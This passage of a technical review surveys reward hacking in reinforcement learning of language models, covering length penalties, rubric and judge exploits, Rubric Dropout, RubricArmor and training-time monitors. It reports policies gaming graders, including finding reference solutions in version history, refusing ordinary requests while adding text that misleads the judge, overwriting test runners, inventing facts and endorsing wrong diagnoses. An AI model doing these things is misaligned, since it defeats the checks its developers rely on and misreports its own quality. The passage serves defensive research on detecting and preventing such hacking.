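This supports the point that a judge's results on a fixed test set may not hold during training. It is unclear how well the monitoring worked, because MiniMax doesn't give the metrics or the number of recalibrations and reports no run without the monitor. Cost is one likely reason it reports no such run. Renting the hardware for the full reinforcement learning run cost about $534,700, and a second full run would have cost about the same.

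Such a monitor also needs a measure of success independent of the biased judge. In mathematics, the known answers provide one. In creative writing, a longer answer might be better, and the developer may need people or a separate validation judge to find out. Recalibration also means that rewards from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable.

### How length penalties work

Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to a judge's bias. When NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on general conversation, the outputs quickly grew longer, but most of the growth was in the model's reasoning, which the judge did not receive. NVIDIA distinguishes this from reward hacking. The extra reasoning probably raised the model's scores, but it used a lot of compute and the prompts rarely needed it.

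NVIDIA's judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and the policy writes 16 for each prompt. The team then adds a length adjustment to each answer's base score:

$$R_i = R_i^{\mathrm{base}} + \lambda\,(w_i - \bar{w}), \qquad w_i = \frac{\ell_{\max}-\ell_i}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

Here ℓ is the length, and *w* is 1 for the shortest output in the group and 0 for the longest. NVIDIA applies the adjustment separately to the reasoning and the answer, with λ set to 0.5 for each. Subtracting the group's average *w* keeps the total reward unchanged.

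The shortest reasoning gets 0.5 more than the longest whether the lengths range from 500 to 4,500 tokens or from 500 to 510, because the size of the difference cancels out. Training therefore always pushes the policy to produce reasoning shorter than its other attempts, even after the excess length is gone.

NVIDIA also gives a bonus of 0.5 for the shortest reasoning and another for the shortest answer, but only if the output's base score is in roughly the top fifth of its group. This quality gate doesn't apply to the basic adjustment. Suppose two answers are equally long. One has a base score of 4.0 and the longest reasoning in the group, while the other has a base score of 3.6 and the shortest reasoning. The adjustment alone puts the worse answer ahead by 0.1. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30 per cent during training without any loss of accuracy, so such reversals may have done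 little harm overall.

Subtracting a penalty is especially risky on hard problems, where most attempts fail. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on relative length. With invented numbers, suppose that long reasoning solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and short reasoning solves it 5 per cent of the time:

| | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
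|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (reward 1) | 10% | 5% |
| Length penalty | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average reward if subtracted | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average reward if used as a factor | 0.080 | 0.048 |

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward makes short failures score higher than long ones. Multiplying the reward by a length factor leaves a failed attempt at zero regardless of its length, so the policy gains nothing by failing early. This works only if the lowest reward is zero. On a scale like LinkedIn's, where the worst outputs earn −1, a factor of 0.8 would raise a long bad output's reward to −0.8.

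A badly chosen length penalty can cancel the benefit of reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training with a rubric reward raised a model's accuracy on a benchmark from 22.8 to 24.6 per cent. The researchers also tested adding a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and removed the entire reward at 16,000. With the penalty, accuracy fell to 20.91 per cent, below that of the SFT model. The median reasoning length was 4,012 tokens, about half the length at which the penalty began. The researchers think the penalty discouraged the long reasoning that some tasks need.

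Training can also fail without a length control. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three rewards for questions about audio. Responses shrank almost to nothing with an outcome reward alone, and grew until training became unstable with a rubric reward but no length penalty. Length stayed steady with both the rubric reward and the penalty.

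A penalty that controls length may not fix the original fault. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained models with rubrics that added up points for separate criteria, and the answers became less appropriate. A variant gave answers that were 42 per cent shorter but no more appropriate, and the researchers concluded that length was "the vehicle, not the cause". Combining the criteria into a single judgement worked much better in medicine. A KL penalty with β at 0.04 restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the model close to its state before training.

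### Constraints that apply for part of a run

Some developers limit the harm a constraint does by applying it only at certain times. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a token limit for each type of task and penalised any response that exceeded it. It later found that models trained under rigid limits often couldn't use extra tokens when they were available and kept cutting their reasoning short, a problem it calls length overfitting.

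Its solution, called Toggle, switches between two phases. In one, the model can use the full token limit. In the other, the reward for output *y* is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\bar r(x) < \lambda \;\text{ or }\; |y| \le \mathrm{budget}(x)\right\}$$

The last factor is 1 if either condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first condition is that the group's average reward on the problem is below a threshold λ, so the budget applies only to problems the model already solves fairly reliably. Moonshot sets each budget at the start of training from the lengths of correct answers. Toggle shortened the output of K2 Thinking, an earlier model, by 25 to 30 per cent on average with little effect on performance. The method requires knowing which answers are correct. A developer with only a judge would have to choose a score that counts as success, and the judge's errors would then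 affect the budget too.

A temporary bonus can help a policy discover useful behaviour. Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among subagents that work in parallel, but in training it tended to do everything alone, so Moonshot added a reward for starting subagents. A policy can exploit this reward by starting many subagents needlessly, so Moonshot also rewarded the share of subtasks that the subagents finished. That could in turn encourage the policy to create very easy subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced both bonuses to zero, so that by the end only the result of the task counted. Neither bonus has the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless, which is a good reason to remove them.

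Cognition, which makes coding tools, trained a bug detector with the company Applied Compute in two phases. The first rewarded only finding bugs, and the shorter second phase also penalised slowness (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing SWE-Check*). The team based the penalty on how long early users waited before switching to something else. When the team had used both aims from the start, the model tended to become very fast but missed real bugs. This is one of the few comparisons in the company reports, although the report gives no figures for it. In the second phase, the model at first became faster with little loss of quality, but quality then began to fall more noticeably, so the team had to choose where to stop.

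The first phase used a gate as well. An AI judge checked each list of reported bugs and set the score to zero if any entry combined two separate issues. Otherwise, the reward was half the precision *P* (the share of reported bugs that were real) plus the recall *R* (the share of real bugs that the model reported). These weights look odd, because early users had complained of false alarms and the team wanted to emphasise precision. The measure it wanted to improve was

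$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \frac{\partial F_\beta/\partial P}{\partial F_\beta/\partial R} = \frac{R^2}{\beta^2 P^2}$$

with β at 0.5 (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty). The team used fixed weights that approximated the slopes of this formula at the start of training. A weight ratio of one half implies that recall was then only about 35 per cent of precision, so improving recall was the quicker way to raise the overall score. If the two had become equal, precision should have counted four times as much as recall instead of half as much. Feng and colleagues report that the slopes did not change drastically during their runs and suggest recalculating the weights if they do. Otherwise, a policy could keep collecting reward for extra bug reports after false alarms had become the bigger problem.

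### Attacking the grader before training

The constraints described so far mostly respond to exploits that developers had already seen or expected. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) describe how Cognition tried to find exploits before training a coding model. The team graded the model with ordinary software tests, rubrics for code quality, and an AI agent that tried out the finished product in a browser. Before training, human experts looked for ways to get around these graders and the team repaired the weaknesses they found, a process Cognition calls reward hardening. Teo and colleagues report that several rounds exposed many gaps in the tests and greatly reduced the number of wrong solutions accepted, but they publish no figures and say the method needs more research.

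Independent work gives an idea of how common gaps in tests may be. Rajan (2026) tried to write incorrect solutions that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, and succeeded on 28.5 per cent of a sample of 49 tasks. With so few tasks, the true share could be anywhere from about 18 to 42 per cent. The success rate was 25 per cent on 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks.

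Rajan also compared the results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks people had rated equally difficult, models scored 14 percentage points higher on those with weak tests. Weak tests also accept honest mistakes, and those tasks may have been easier in ways the ratings missed, so the gap doesn't show that the models deliberately cheated.

To repair a weak task, Rajan generates new tests and discards any that the reference solution fails. An AI judge then assesses the rest. These tests may still reject other correct solutions, and a policy trained on such tests would learn to imitate the reference solution's style. Adding tests can therefore reduce the number of incorrect solutions accepted but increase the number of correct ones rejected, so a developer needs to count both.

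Even careful experts will miss some weaknesses, because a training run generates far more outputs than they can try. A trick that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would appear about 92 times in one pass through the DeepSeekMath question pool, which produces 9.2 million outputs. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe an exploit that surfaced only during training at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, a model's score on a coding benchmark jumped by 20 per cent to about 64 per cent, which would have put it in first place. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. The model had found the reference solutions in the old version history that came with the tasks. After the team removed this history, a review of the outputs uncovered more reward hacking.

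Hardening also doesn't correct habits that the graders don't penalise. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that as Cognition increased the amount of reinforcement learning for its next model, its staff noticed the model overthinking and checking its work too often.

### Choosing between the constraints

| Constraint | What it blocks | What it costs | How a policy can get around it |
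|---|---|---|---|
| Coded gate | Outputs that fail a fixed check | No signal when a whole group fails | Refuse, say less, or write valid output with the wrong meaning |
| Rubric rule | A trick that the judge can recognise | May suppress honest caveats | Use the trick in another form or place |
| Length penalty | Padding and excessive reasoning | Lower accuracy on hard tasks | Give short, shallow answers |
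| Length monitoring with recalibration | Growth that brings no improvement | Staff time and a reward that changes during training | Exploit errors unrelated to length |
| Temporary bonus | Failure to try a useful behaviour | A schedule to tune | Perform the behaviour without purpose while the bonus lasts |
| Attack on the grader | Weaknesses that the attackers find | Expert time, and some correct answers rejected | Find a weakness that they missed |

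A developer who can describe an error exactly should usually start with a coded check. The check needs another rule to cover refusals and very short answers, since those are the easiest ways to get past it. Length is harder to control with a fixed rule because the right length varies by task. Moonshot's conditional budget and Cognition's late penalty both address this by letting the model learn the task before training it to be brief.

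Of the methods in the table, only attacking the grader and monitoring the run can reveal an error nobody has described yet. But MiniMax's monitor tracked only growth in length, so it would have missed Shopify's tag filters, which were no longer than correct ones.

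## Experiments that train against one judge and grade with another

Few companies train a comparison model to test whether a fix for reward hacking worked. Researchers have begun to run such comparisons on smaller models, mostly using the same design. They train a policy against a weaker judge (the proxy), save a copy of the policy at regular intervals, and have a stronger judge (the gold judge) grade each copy's outputs. Gao and colleagues used this design with reward models in 2022, and the 2026 experiments apply it to AI judges.

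### What it means when the curves part

The researchers look for the point where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Suppose both judges use the same scale, and treat each average score as true quality plus that judge's average bias, *b*. Quality cancels when one change is subtracted from the other, so between two checkpoints the proxy score *P* and the gold score *G* satisfy

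$$\Delta P - \Delta G = \Delta b_P - \Delta b_G$$

If both biases stay fixed, the right-hand side is zero, so the curves rise and fall together even if they lie far apart. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *Rubric Dropout*, where they ignore the size of the gap and check only whether the curves diverge.

You can't tell from a growing gap between the two judges' scores which judge's error changed. If training makes answers longer and the gold judge penalizes length more than people do, the gold score can fall while quality stays the same. Both scores can also rise without an improvement in quality if both judges increasingly overrate the answers.

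The baseline runs in *Rubric Dropout* follow the usual pattern. The team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs at least 20 times as much per token as the proxy, which makes it too expensive to grade every rollout. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5.

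The outputs themselves suggest that the policy had gotten worse. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question hit the length limit.

### Reasoning judges as the source of reward

Judges that reason before giving a score usually do better on fixed tests, so they might also be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored outputs from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 judges.

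Some of these judges learned to output only a score. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through a round of GRPO that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The team used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 117,000 other prompts, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Training against a judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking in every policy. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. Using a larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also came close to 9, but their gold scores rose too.

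The table compares this outcome with how well each judge agreed with the gold judge before any policy trained against it. Krippendorff's alpha (multiplied by 100 here) measures this agreement. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also gives partial credit for near misses on a numerical scale.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' result under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
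| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |

A judge's agreement on fixed outputs did not predict the result of training against it. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while using the one with the lowest agreement led to high gold scores.

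But those high scores were misleading. The team read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the gold judge into approving the refusals. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulative outputs, because the team had seen some in earlier trials. Several further changes to the prompt failed to stop the exploit.

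The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing a model's answers with those of a reference model. The same policy scored 89.6 per cent on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. Another policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, had also learned to mislead the grader. It scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The other two base models, trained against single-answer judges, scored much lower on the benchmark.

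The most likely explanation for the results in the table is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also acquires its blind spots. A policy that learns to fool this judge then fools the gold judge too, so both biases in the equation grow together. Policies also exploited the 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without imitation, but they did not earn high gold scores, which fits this explanation. The length of the reasoning also seems to matter. Imitation judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to more hacking than those that wrote 200, and neither led to gold scores as high as the judge that wrote almost 1,000.

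Scores from a stronger validation judge can therefore rise even when the model hasn't improved. Using a judge from another developer might help, but this study gives little evidence either way, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Counting refused requests would have been easy and would probably have exposed this exploit. Gold scores also rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which was another clue. A developer who sees such a jump should read the outputs before concluding that the model has improved.

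Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute. The team used 32 GPUs to train each policy and, by default, another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours.

### Errors in applying a rubric

A rubric breaks the judge's task into smaller decisions, but policies can exploit those too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own list of weighted criteria. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A gold panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results.

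Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept and asked how many of them all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts, and *w* is a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge accepts the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint. *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

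| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% | 15–21%, no rise | 19–28%, no rise |

The rise in the rate is more informative than its level. A criterion counts as newly accepted only if the judge's verdict has just changed, so newly accepted criteria over-represent borderline cases, where verdicts are erratic. The rate of 39 per cent at the first checkpoint could therefore be mostly ordinary error. Some apparent mistakes by the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may also be the panel's, because this judge matched the labels of medical and science experts about as well as each panel member did.

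HealthBench, an outside benchmark, supports the result for the weak judge. The score of the policy trained against that judge peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained against the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

The team used GPT-5.4 to describe each of 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

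- **Accepting part of a requirement (36.0 per cent).** A criterion might ask for a drug's dose and its side effects, and the judge accepts an answer that gives only the dose.
- **Crediting what the answer doesn't state (34.6 per cent).** The judge infers a claim from context or overlooks a missing reason.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4 per cent).** The answer mentions the right topic, or a related concept, but not the specific point.

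The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. These proportions also hardly changed during training. A developer could therefore look for these errors in a small sample before training and split compound criteria into separate ones, though the team did not test that remedy.

### Faults in the rubric itself

Some problems remained even with a better judge. Panel models using the rubric preferred the policy trained against the strong medical judge to the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel models preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

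The rubrics put 90.2 per cent of their weight on things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should mention, but cannot list every way it might be wrong or tedious. Training on these rubrics made the policy write more. Its medical answers became 2.8 times as long, even with the strong judge, and contained more incorrect claims.

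The strong judge still reduced the decline in the panel's overall ratings, given without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The size of these declines depends partly on the panel's instructions to rate conciseness and mark down long lists containing errors. A patient who wanted every possibility covered might have rated the longer answers higher. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link to the rubric's weights as a correlation because they did not train a policy with different weights.

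### Which biases a policy finds, and when

Experimenters can more easily tell when hacking starts if they have planted the bias themselves. Wang and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking appeared in the theory section, trained Qwen3-4B on a clean judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The clean score served as the gold score, so they knew exactly how much of the reward was unearned. Both judges used Qwen3.5-27B.

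They set the onset at the first step where the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common in high-scoring outputs. They also used an odds ratio to measure how the feature related to quality during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good outputs than in bad ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
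|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| A fixed output format | Following instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Features that correlated with good answers spread sooner, as the simple model in the theory section predicts. In that model, earned reward pushes such a feature in the same direction as the bonus. However, six runs is a small sample, and the table omits the two in which hacking never began.

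Once hacking had started, most of the features spread quickly, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Qwen3-4B could produce the format only 66 per cent of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. GRPO's normalisation may also help explain why the size of the bonus mattered so little.

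The damage could be hard to see on a general benchmark. After training on instructions, the policy given the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of precise instruction following, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the policy given the bonus scored slightly higher (10.5 against 8.5).

### Detecting the turning point without a gold judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how probable the policy found each answer with and without the rubric in view. The average difference per token is

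$$\Delta = \overline{\log \pi(y \mid x)} - \overline{\log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})}$$

This measure is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score could not be used to locate the panel score's peak, since with the weak judge it was still at or near its highest at the end of the run.

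It is less clear how much a developer gains by stopping there. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three policy sizes, stopping at the signal's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 per cent below the best. Stopping at the training judge's peak gave a score 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below the best, which is not much worse. The benefit should be larger where the gold score collapses, as it did on the science questions in *Rubric Dropout*, but nobody has tested the signal in such a case.

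Wang and colleagues instead gave a language-model agent the training log, which included prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores but not the clean scores. The agent compared early and late outputs, guessed what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. Across the six runs with hacking, its best version's estimate was off from the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. The agent needs outputs from after the onset, so it is better at choosing which checkpoint to go back to than at giving an early warning. The comparison also does not measure false alarms, because every run in it contained hacking.

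### Rubric Dropout

If policies exploit a rubric because it never changes, a developer can change it during training. *Rubric Dropout* does this by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step:

1. The judge grades every criterion as usual.
2. The program picks a random share of the prompt's criteria to drop, typically 30 to 50 per cent, and always keeps at least three.
3. It calculates the reward of all rollouts for that prompt from the same remaining criteria, so that they stay comparable.
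4. At the next step it draws a new selection. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Suppose a policy has learned that a bulleted summary satisfies "well organised" on every prompt. With dropout, the summary earns nothing at the steps where that criterion is missing. For criterion *k*, let *w* be its weight and δ the rollout's lead over its group. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, then the rollout's total lead *u*, before GRPO divides by the spread, has

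$$\mathrm{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

If *f* is 0.5 and every criterion has a weight of 1, a lead of 1 on one criterion has the same expected total as leads of 0.1 on each of ten, namely 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the single criterion but 0.16 for the ten, so dropout adds much more noise to a reward that depends on one criterion than to one spread over many. Dropout doesn't change the average direction of training, and noise mostly cancels over a long run, so dropout would probably slow hacking rather than stop it.

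The results fit that expectation. The table shows gold scores with half of the criteria dropped:

| Task and policy size | No dropout, best checkpoint | No dropout, steps 400–600 | Dropout, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
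| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in five of the six rows, but in every row the best checkpoint without dropout beat the late average with it. A developer who can do occasional gold grading would therefore gain more by stopping at the peak. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set inflates its score a little, but not by 10 points. Dropout makes more sense when nobody can locate a run's peak, because it needs no extra judge calls and lowered the reward on training prompts by less than a point. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly lower gold score than no dropout.

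Nearly all of these figures come from single runs. The team repeated the dropout run only for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and the second run scored 23.1 instead of 26.2. That eliminates the three-point gain in the table and makes the smaller medical gains hard to trust. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at all three sizes and with both 30 and 50 per cent dropout.

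A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. If two criteria cover almost the same thing, dropping half of the criteria independently removes both a quarter of the time, while dropping them as a block removes both half of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain (25.9 against 23.1) comes from the later runs of the repeated medical setting. In the earlier runs of that setting, Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout (25.1 against 26.2).

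### ImpossibleRubrics

Dropout doesn't fix a faulty rubric, so a developer may prefer to test rubrics before training. Models now write many rubrics, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for these generated rubrics. Each of its 169 tasks requires a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. An honest answer has to explain that the evidence is insufficient, and a good rubric should reward that explanation.

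For each task, a model first writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, then writes an answer designed to score as high as possible under that rubric. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the attack and a prepared honest answer. Claude Opus 5, as the oracle, checks the attack against a certificate that lists the claims the evidence allows and forbids. The rubric fails if the attack violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

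One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no prevention trials and no such probability. But one criterion in a generated rubric gave full marks for answering "0.0%", which treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect. The attack response scored 100 points and the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, attacks beat 8 per cent of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and 26 per cent of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36 to 98 per cent. Adding a sentence that told the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate for three models, from 36 to 22 per cent, from 42 to 36 and from 67 to 49. Only the last drop was statistically clear. Rubrics written directly from the certificates never failed, which shows that better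 rubrics are possible, though the oracle used the same certificates.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of oracle. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, Claude Opus 5 found 15 failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 34. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing rubric writers under one oracle than for estimating how often rubrics fail. Results also vary between rubrics that the same model writes for the same task. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that did not.

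Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, but they tested a milder kind of pressure on 18 tasks. For each task, they had a model write five ordinary answers and selected the one that scored best on the rubric. The selected answer was honest on all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. On the other five, none of the answers was honest. A weakness that a determined attacker finds may therefore do no harm under light selection, but it is unknown how much of it a long training run would find.

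The test needs only four model calls per rubric, but it also needs a certificate for each task, and certificates take a lot of work. One author inspected and revised all 169 by hand. A company could write a few dozen for its own product, perhaps based on requests that its assistant should refuse or correct.

### RubricArmor

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, turn the attack into a way of improving the rubric, much as Cognition's experts did by hand with their graders. Their method, RubricArmor, works on one prompt at a time, before training:

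1. A model writes a first rubric.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
3. The judge that will later supply the reward checks that the answer really earns full marks.
4. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
5. A repair agent revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.
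6. The loop repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no accepted change.

In one example, the task is to name the capital of France. The first rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches the mistake.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics written in one go identified the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 77.1 per cent for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from adding criteria.

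The team then trained three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, the smallest policy's win rate against a reference model rose from 15.6 per cent to 18.2 with one-go rubrics and to 24.3 with RubricArmor. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, which rose from 40.0 per cent to 41.7 with one-go rubrics and to 42.4 with RubricArmor. All three policies also did better with RubricArmor than with one-go rubrics on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training.

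This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking. The study reports final scores and doesn't track proxy and gold scores through training, so it can't show whether the repaired rubrics delayed or prevented a divergence between them. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward, and GPT-4.1 graded the final policies. Given the Meta experiment's results with GPT-4.1, a judge from another developer would have been better. The repairs also address particular defects, so a check for the wrong continent won't catch a false population figure.

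A successful round takes at least six model calls. Four such rounds take at least 24, which is the number of outputs to grade for one prompt during training (8 rollouts in each of 3 epochs). These calls are made only once and would matter less in a larger run, but they still add substantial compute. The quality judge can also be wrong, in which case the repair adds a bad criterion.

### Small policies and artificial gold judges

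Most of the policies in these experiments have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. In the one direct test, size alone did not protect against hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points at every size. The larger policies also earned higher panel scores, so they learned more of the real task.

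An 8-billion-parameter policy fooled a judge with about 120 billion parameters, so it is risky to assume that a small production model can't fool a frontier judge. It is less clear what a frontier policy would do. It might find subtler exploits or find them sooner, and in either case the step numbers reported here would not apply.

Run length also limits these results. The strong-judge runs of Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL penalty and lasted fewer than 500 steps. GPT-OSS-120B worked well as their training judge, but it was fooled as a gold judge in the Meta experiment, where scores jumped only after 700 steps. Steps differ in size between the two studies, so the comparison is a reason for caution but does not show that a longer run would have failed.

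Models produced the gold scores in all of these experiments, and their errors could distort the results in either direction. A panel told to value brevity may exaggerate the harm, while a judge that rewards the exploit hides the harm completely. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts, but on answers from GPT-4 models that had not been trained against the judges being tested. The same comparison on answers from a late checkpoint would be more informative. Even an informal check can be decisive. At Meta, the exploit behind a near-perfect gold score became obvious once people read the outputs.

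## Experiments on monitors and other defences during training

The researchers at Meta found the exploit by reading outputs after the policy had learned it. To prevent it from spreading at all, a developer needs a monitor, which checks outputs during the run and flags suspected reward hacking. The developer then has to decide what to do with a flagged rollout. Giving it a lower reward, the obvious choice, can backfire.

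In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared several defences against reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks and ran every condition with ten random seeds, so their results depend less on chance than most of those described so far.

| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
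| Medical chat | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for otherwise agreeing with the patient | Accept the patient's own wrong diagnosis |
| Biographies | The number of facts, the share that are true, and a judge's quality score | Add many invented facts |

The medical reward imitates a judge that mostly values correct answers but overrates agreement. Nobody prompted or fine-tuned the model to use the loopholes. In the coding task, all ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking, meaning outputs using the loophole outnumbered correct ones.

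The team tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe on the policy's internal activations, trained on data from other tasks. The other was a large language model, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. Each monitor produces a score, and the team set the threshold for raising a flag by the false-positive rate, usually at the point where the monitor flags 5 per cent of honest outputs.

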